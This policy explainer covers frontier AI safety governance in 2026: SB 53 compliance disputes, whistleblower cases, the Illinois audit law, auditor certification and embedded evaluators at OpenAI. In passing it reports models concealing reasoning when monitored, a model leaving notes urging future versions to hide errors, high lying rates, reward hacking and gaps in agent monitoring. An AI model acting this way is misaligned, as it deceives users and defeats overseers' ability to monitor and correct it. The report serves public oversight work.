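Nolan asked the attorney general's office about the case in February. The office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

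### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI set three severity tiers for each risk except manipulation, where it was still working out its approach.

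According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The models' system cards also had no section on loss of control. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

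OpenAI published ratings under the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The framework has no separate category for loss of control.

The Midas Project's case is weaker on the tiers than on the missing assessment. OpenAI wrote in its new framework that it would estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework, and OpenAI had written that it was already estimating loss-of-control risks. OpenAI could answer that its self-improvement rating covers part of that risk and that it had called most of the other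 loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. Under the new framework, a model that can evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, meets part of the Tier 2 description. If OpenAI had published Astra's tier, people deciding whether to use the model would have known whether OpenAI thought it could reliably evade monitoring.

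OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations. Customers can learn from this which document OpenAI mainly uses, but not why it left loss of control out of the system cards. No official finding on the Midas Project's claims has become public.

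### Why a binding promise may be narrower

OpenAI's two frameworks show how a company might respond when it can be fined for breaking its promises. Not For Private Gain calls the newer one a "watered-down version" of the older one. The main differences are:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own safety policy | Compliance with California and EU rules |
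| Response to the greatest dangers | Stop further development of a model that reaches a Critical level | Don't release a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model crosses a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations |
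| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| Loss of control | No separate category | One of four categories |

The word "may" is probably the most important change for accountability, because if OpenAI released a model without consulting any outside expert, it would be hard to show that it had broken the newer framework. The newer framework also no longer defines the Safety Advisory Group's role, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible for a decision. OpenAI refers readers back to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases.

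When OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said the Preparedness Framework would still guide its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. This is partly reasonable, because a company can set itself ambitious goals and revise them as it learns, while promising regulators only what it is sure it can deliver. The newer framework is also broader in places, since it adds loss of control and manipulation. But the critics' list includes promises OpenAI had already made, and customers can reasonably ask why it was unwilling to make them binding.

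Anthropic did something similar before OpenAI. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect that defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety standards.

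Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, if he is right, a strict promise can make a company's risk assessments less reliable, particularly when the company does those assessments itself.

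Outsiders can also tell more easily when a company breaks a precise promise than a vague one, such as a promise to keep risk "acceptable." In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the rule did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could compare the result with the limit and ask for an explanation.

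Companies can't escape SB 53 altogether by moving their promises into a voluntary document. If OpenAI claimed it was following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't, the attorney general could argue that the claim was a misleading statement about how the company managed catastrophic risk. He would have a harder case if OpenAI simply changed the document or let it go out of date.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was already out of date by September 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. OpenAI had also intended to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but it rated Astra Critical before adding them. It had announced in August that it would update the framework and adopt new safeguards. The coalition objects that OpenAI was devising those safeguards when it already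 needed them.

### How New York and the European Union compare

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show compliance with the EU law by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

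| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility inside the company | Developer describes its internal governance | Much the same as California | Code signatories assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, including the board |
| What the regulator receives | Incident reports within 15 days and summaries of internal-use risks | Incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework, a report on each model, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
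| What the company publishes | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Summaries of both, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's regulator, the AI Office, gets much more information than California does, but the public may get less. If OpenAI recorded a loss-of-control tier for Astra in the model report it prepares for the AI Office, European officials could read it but customers could not. The Code also sets a higher standard for the framework. METR (2025), a sample framework based on the Code and SB 53, quotes the Code's requirement that signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework that goes beyond best practice, so matching what other companies do would not be enough.

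EU rules have also made OpenAI more specific about who is responsible. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assigns oversight of serious risks in the EU to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. For California, it names only a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC. The framework doesn't explain how the Irish directors could stop a release that executives in San Francisco had approved, so outsiders may still not know who made the decision.

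Even a clear list of responsibilities can go out of date. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. SB 53 requires a company to publish material changes to its framework, but a company can often reorganise staff without changing the framework.

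CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resembled the industry's existing practices had become law. Lawmakers also scaled back SB 53 by removing annual outside audits, which would have begun in 2030 under the earlier draft analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. Supporters of the lighter approach, such as the policy analyst Dean Ball, argue that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to write technical standards into law.

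### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws, possibly because they allow more than fines. The attorney general wants the court to change how OpenAI tests its models, but SB 53 provides only fines for breaking a framework or failing to produce a report. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

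The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, but no such fine is publicly known. The maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, which would be much harder to ignore than California's maximum. European officials do receive some information about incidents, such as OpenAI's report on the German wiki. New York can't yet enforce its rules because they haven't taken effect.

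A lack of fines during a law's first year is weak evidence that companies are obeying it, because investigations take time and much of the relevant information is confidential. It also means outsiders have no ruling on how closely a company must follow its framework, or on whose interpretation is correct when the company and its critics disagree about the wording.

### Employees as a source of information

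Regulators may learn about a broken promise only if an employee tells them. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company must not punish them for reporting or make them sign contracts that prevent them from doing so.

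Suppose a safety researcher tells the attorney general that managers ignored a failed test, and the company dismisses her a month later. If she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her considerably because the company holds most of the records about why it acted. She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her dismissal might discourage colleagues from speaking up.

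Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report. This could help warnings reach a board when managers would rather keep them quiet. After a serious incident, investigators could ask whether anyone used the channel and when the directors saw the report.

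SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. Lawmakers removed contractors from them, and they don't cover reports to journalists or outside safety organisations. Other California law protects some reports by employees whose jobs don't involve safety. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will see only anonymised yearly totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

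### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their outside investigation. The three then published a letter to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies.

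The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside safety assessors into the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers wrote that OpenAI's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also said they had acted within the company's working norms and had talked to directors and senior executives about their contacts with outside organisations.

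Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. The letter says she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

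OpenAI gave a different explanation in a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

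The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and METR declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can mishandle confidential information and also be a critic whom managers are glad to see leave. OpenAI's claims would be easier to assess if it released the policies, a dated description of each violation, and evidence of how it had treated other employees who did the same things. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects employees in many cases, but Balesni had publicly invited it to tell the three of them its concerns directly.

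SB 53 might not help the three people OpenAI dismissed much if they sued over their contacts with METR, because the law does not protect reports made to METR. They would have a stronger case if they could show that they had also warned a manager about a serious danger or a violation of SB 53, and that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

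OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its promise about outside assessors will be the easiest to check, because the company said it was finalising contracts with them and would announce the details within weeks.

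## Illinois's audit law and the proposals for certified auditors

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks and several related rules. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. California lawmakers had removed a requirement for annual outside audits from their own bill, SB 53, before they passed it.

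The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise resembles SB 53. It defines catastrophic risk the same way, and its audit requirement applies to developers above the same computing power and revenue thresholds. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds no comparable audit requirement in California or New York. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough, while Illinois is the first state to require annual audits.

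### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit covers section 10 of the law, which contains duties much like SB 53's on safety frameworks, reports on new models, risks from internal use and misleading statements. An auditor could have helped in the dispute over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex by looking for drafts or messages showing how OpenAI's staff understood the requirement before the release. The Midas Project could read only what OpenAI had published.

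The auditor does not have to decide whether a company's rules are good enough. If a framework allows a release after one weak test, the company can pass its audit by running that test. But the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of the framework and given them enough power to carry it out. SB 53 does not require a company to disclose who approves a release, so this assessment could become one of the most useful parts of the audit report.

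The audit does not directly cover incident reports or whistleblower protections, because they are in other sections of the law. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The framework must describe a procedure for handling incidents, so an auditor could confirm that a company has one without checking whether it told the state about a particular incident.

### Who may audit and who can read the report

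The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of the most advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

The company must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive papers on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes may find it hard to defend a critical finding a year later.

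The auditor must sign a report describing the methods and information used, any conflicts of interest, whether the company "substantially complied", and any material deviations and the reasons for them. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear long after January 2028.

The company decides what to redact, on grounds much like those in SB 53, such as trade secrets and security. Most of these grounds would hardly justify hiding the name of the executive responsible for the framework. State officials may not see much more than the public does, because the law gives them access to the report "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some.

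### What follows from a bad audit

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue under the law. A bad audit carries no penalty of its own, but the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, and a published audit might supply much of the evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The law also doesn't require the company to delay a release, correct problems the audit finds or show the report to its directors. A hospital could read that a developer had skipped a required safety test while the model stayed on sale, but it could raise the signed finding with the developer before renewing its contract.

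SB 315 will also create a limited record of who owns AI developers, which bears on leadership stability. From January 2027, a privately held developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, and who has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the law doesn't clearly require it to publish their owners' names.

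### California will certify auditors without requiring audits

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors who have shown they can expertly assess the risks of AI systems. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can qualify and when they should lose the status, for example for misleading the agency or failing to protect data. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

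The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls this framework voluntary. Developers do have one legal reason to use it, since an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model, although it does not settle the case.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. One set would have covered compliance with the law, and the other would have been more demanding and based on emerging best practice. The second set would have given auditors a basis for judging whether a company's rules were good enough. The signed law leaves out the commission and does not require two sets.

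The other law, California's AB 1405, governs who may sell audits. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by January 2029, after which nobody can offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an audit of those frameworks should count as a covered audit.

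Under AB 1405, auditors cannot negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there until 12 months after the audit. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside "auditor or evaluator", and designate an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

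The outside assessor's job is to check whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a limited task, because a monitor designed to catch only one kind of cyberattack can operate as intended and still miss the others.

The accord is stronger than the Illinois law in one respect. It requires the board committee to receive the assessors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Anthropic's safety and risk committee already seems to fit the description. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might too, if a committee of its parent's board counts.

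No regulator can fine a company for breaking the accord, and its clause on outside assessors doesn't mention publishing their findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose an evaluator to test one model and claim to have kept its promise. The signatories did agree to meet to develop standards, and accepted that turning the promises into law might make sense.

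| | Must a developer hire an auditor? | Does the auditor judge the model? | Does the auditor check the company's own rules? | Does the auditor judge whether those rules are good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Only as evidence of compliance | Yes | Not required |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, its risks | Possibly | Depends on the audit and future criteria |
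| California AB 1405 | No | Only as evidence of compliance | Yes, where state law makes them binding | Not required |
| White House Accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary promise | Possibly | Partly, by checking that controls work as intended | Not required |

### What each level of assurance would allow an auditor to conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose much broader audits than Illinois requires. Their auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. Besides misuse and unintended behaviour, the audits would cover theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A hospital worried about leaked patient records would learn more from such an audit than from an Illinois one, which mainly covers catastrophic risks.

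How much an auditor can conclude depends on access. Suppose a company claims that its AI agents cannot reach the internet during security tests. Under the paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the work might look like this:

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. It might examine a test environment and the logs the company supplied, then conclude that this environment was closed on those dates.
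- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material and relies less on the company's statements. It might choose which tests to examine, interview the staff who ran them and read the approvals. It could then say whether the company as a whole keeps its tests closed and responds when one goes wrong.
- At AAL-3, the auditor would take still less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It might collect logs directly from the company's computers, and could then reach a conclusion that depended much less on the honesty of the staff.
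- At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception. It would probably have to account for all the company's computing power, because a dishonest company could run a dangerous test on machines it had never mentioned.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. It also recommends that companies start testing ways to reach the top two levels, which aren't feasible yet. Illinois's law does not name a level. It requires auditors to look at the whole company, which suggests something close to AAL-2, but how close will depend on what counts as "reasonably necessary" access.

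Brundage and colleagues suggest that material too sensitive to share widely be shown on site to only part of the audit team, or summarised by an AI system. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI for fields such as health and defence. A company that ignored a small fine might still accept an audit to win a large contract.

### Compliance reviews and internal audit

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to the Illinois audit. An outsider would check whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to control the risks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised compliance reviews.

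The paper offers companies several versions of the review. In the least demanding, an accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place and doesn't delay any release to wait for the result. In the most demanding, accountants and technical experts examine everything from internal reports to computer code every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and doesn't take certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

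The least demanding version might help managers notice a missing procedure, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. A company could announce that a major accounting firm had reviewed its safety framework without disclosing a failing result. Illinois at least requires companies to publish the findings, although it doesn't make a model's release depend on them.

Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Homewood and colleagues also warn that staff may censor themselves. At OpenAI, for example, employees who heard Tomek Korbak's disputed account of his dismissal might be careful about what they told an auditor.

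Another option is internal audit, a team of employees who check other departments and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the paper, has argued elsewhere that developers of the most advanced AI need one. The team would work at the company all year and could follow up on a problem the day it appeared. It could also help part-time directors, such as those on OpenAI's safety committee, who otherwise depend on the managers they oversee. But outsiders rarely see internal audit reports, and the team's members may worry about their careers if they criticise the chief executive. Internal audit is therefore most useful to the public when an outside auditor can read its reports and check what managers did about them.

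### An audit of one release decision

Suppose a developer's framework has three requirements for releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills. The safeguards must block at least 95% of test requests for attack code, an internal safety group must confirm this in writing, and a board committee must approve the release. In early March, tests show that a new model has crossed the threshold for dangerous hacking skills. The company releases it on 20 March.

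An auditor examining this decision would ask for:

- the framework in force on 20 March, and any recent changes to it
- the results of all the tests, including runs that staff stopped or discarded
- records showing which version of the model staff tested and which one the company released
- the safety group's written advice, with earlier drafts and any objections
- the papers the board committee received, and the date it received them
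- the committee's minutes, including who attended, who stepped aside and how members voted
- the instruction to release the model, and the computer logs from that day
- the published system card
- any incidents or employee warnings involving the model

The auditor would then compare these records and interview the people who made them. For instance, the minutes might show that the committee approved the release on 18 March, while the logs show that customers could already use the model on 17 March. Comparing the system card with the full test results would show whether the company had left out unfavorable results.

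Illinois does not prescribe the wording of a conclusion beyond requiring the auditor to describe whether the company substantially complied. Financial auditors use standard types of opinion, which an AI auditor could adapt:

- A clean conclusion: "In our opinion, the company complied in all material respects with its framework when it released the model on 20 March."
- A qualified conclusion: "Except that the company tested its safeguards on an earlier version of the model, it complied in all material respects with its framework."
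- An adverse conclusion: "The company did not comply with its framework. Its safeguards blocked 81% of test requests, and it released the model before the board committee had approved it."

In financial auditing, a qualified opinion means a problem is serious but confined to one area. An adverse opinion means the problems are so widespread that readers should not rely on the accounts. An auditor can also decline to give an opinion because evidence is missing. This might happen, for example, if the developer refused to hand over the discarded test runs, and customers should treat a declined opinion as a warning.

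Even a clean conclusion would not show that the model was safe. Safeguards that block 95% of requests would let through about 50 of every 1,000, which might be enough for a determined criminal. Someone would have to review the framework's adequacy to find out whether 95% was a sensible limit, and test the model again to find out whether the safeguards still worked after the release.

### Are there enough standards and auditors?

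The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants developed standards under that name for financial statements, so the standards cover how to plan an audit and gather evidence but not how many hacking tests a model needs. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each promise in a company's framework into a specific control and checking whether that control exists. This makes a compliance audit possible now, before experts agree on what a good framework contains.

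Auditing a company against its own promises works only if the promises are precise. An auditor can check whether a board committee approved a release, but has little to check in OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside experts. Audits could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, as fines already seem to have done. Anyone reading a clean audit report should also check how much the company promised.

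Few people understand both auditing and the most advanced AI models. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with a specialist such as METR, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with different certificates for different skills. The shortage may be manageable at first because few companies are large enough to need an Illinois audit. But many of the best-qualified people have worked for these companies or may want to. A rule against joining a company soon after auditing it would therefore protect auditors' independence but make them harder to recruit.

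### What Enron showed about paying auditors

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using separate entities to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost both if an auditor upset Enron's managers. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

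Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The law made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the lead audit partner to change every five years. Accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another until the law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

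These changes removed some of the worst conflicts, but companies still pay their own auditors, and audit quality remains uneven. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It tends to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because some of its staff had cheated on PCAOB inspections by using stolen information about which audits would be inspected.

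Illinois has adopted only some of the lessons. Its law bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but does not require independent directors to choose the auditor or the lead auditor to change. The ban on a "financial interest" may not cover consulting work, which was a large part of the problem at Enron. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover free computing credit of the kind METR used at OpenAI.

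Illinois also has no body that inspects auditors' work, although California will be able to investigate the auditors on its registry. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for research into other ways of paying them. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law. If the state also used the fee to pay for audits and chose the auditors itself, companies could not pick lenient ones.

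### Can auditors keep secrets?

An auditor who sees a model's code, its security weaknesses and the company's release plans could leak them or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers all kinds of outsiders, so it doesn't show that auditors are especially dangerous, but each new person with access adds some risk.

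Banks and cloud companies already manage this risk. They record which files a reviewer opens, limit each person to part of the material and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviewers may also find weaknesses before an attacker does. The precautions are enough for most records in the release example, because documents such as committee minutes wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. There is a much stronger case for restricting access to the model itself and to details of how to defeat its safeguards.

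### False comfort

On 24 February 2023, KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion on its accounts. The bank collapsed two weeks later, after its customers rushed to withdraw their money. KPMG stood by its audit. A bank can collapse soon after a clean opinion because the opinion means that its accounts are fairly presented, not that it will survive. Many people who saw the opinion probably expected more from it, and readers could easily make the same mistake with a statement that an AI company complied with its safety framework.

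Audits of AI companies also go out of date much faster than financial audits. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, with new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Illinois requires only a yearly audit and sets no expiry date. If a company replaced its main model after its last audit, a customer could still learn from the report whether the board committee usually saw test results before a release, but not whether anyone had tested the new model properly.

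## Independent evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer, with access to its internal models, data and staff. Embedded evaluators can examine a model while the company is still training it, whereas an auditor who visits once a year can miss most of what happens between visits. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in an essay that AI companies bring in such evaluators, and Anthropic pledged to give them what thezvi calls "employee-level access". On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He called it "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

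Neither phrase has an agreed legal meaning, but METR suggested a practical one in October. Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and computer systems as an employee studying similar questions, including the code used to train models (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

### What evaluators could see and publish before

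Until recently, outside testers often got a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Other risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's account of the break-in supports the conclusion.

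Evaluators also had little freedom to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. Later that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week embedded trial, separate from their investigation of the break-in. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

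Evaluators may also choose to limit what they report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a voluntary assessment of several companies, METR acknowledged that it had tried not to invite safety comparisons between them, though these would have been useful to a customer choosing between two developers. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

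### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, the day California sued the company. All four will study the models and their safeguards, but their access differs considerably.

| Evaluator | Question | Staff and duration | Access | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine the controls on them, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports |
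| METR | Did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind in ways OpenAI missed? | Unclear | Versions of the model saved during that run, samples of its work, and monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour? | Embedded staff for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and their results, and safety documents; approved employees | One report, covering released models only |
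| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons as the work progresses |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Evidence could prove any of these claims false, so Apollo's findings should be more useful than a general opinion on whether OpenAI is careful. OpenAI already had reason to check them, having reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

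Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project as building on earlier joint work with OpenAI. That experience should help Apollo's team know where to look, but it also means Apollo has a working relationship to protect.

METR's work at OpenAI covers one run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

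Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

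Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Outsiders could learn a lot from a refusal. For example, if OpenAI refused to share the results of a test it had stopped early, a customer would know to ask about that test.

Goodfire will use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to monitor training and find faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. In thezvi, Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent check on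 the company unless Goodfire publishes findings that OpenAI would rather have kept private.

### What Apollo may publish

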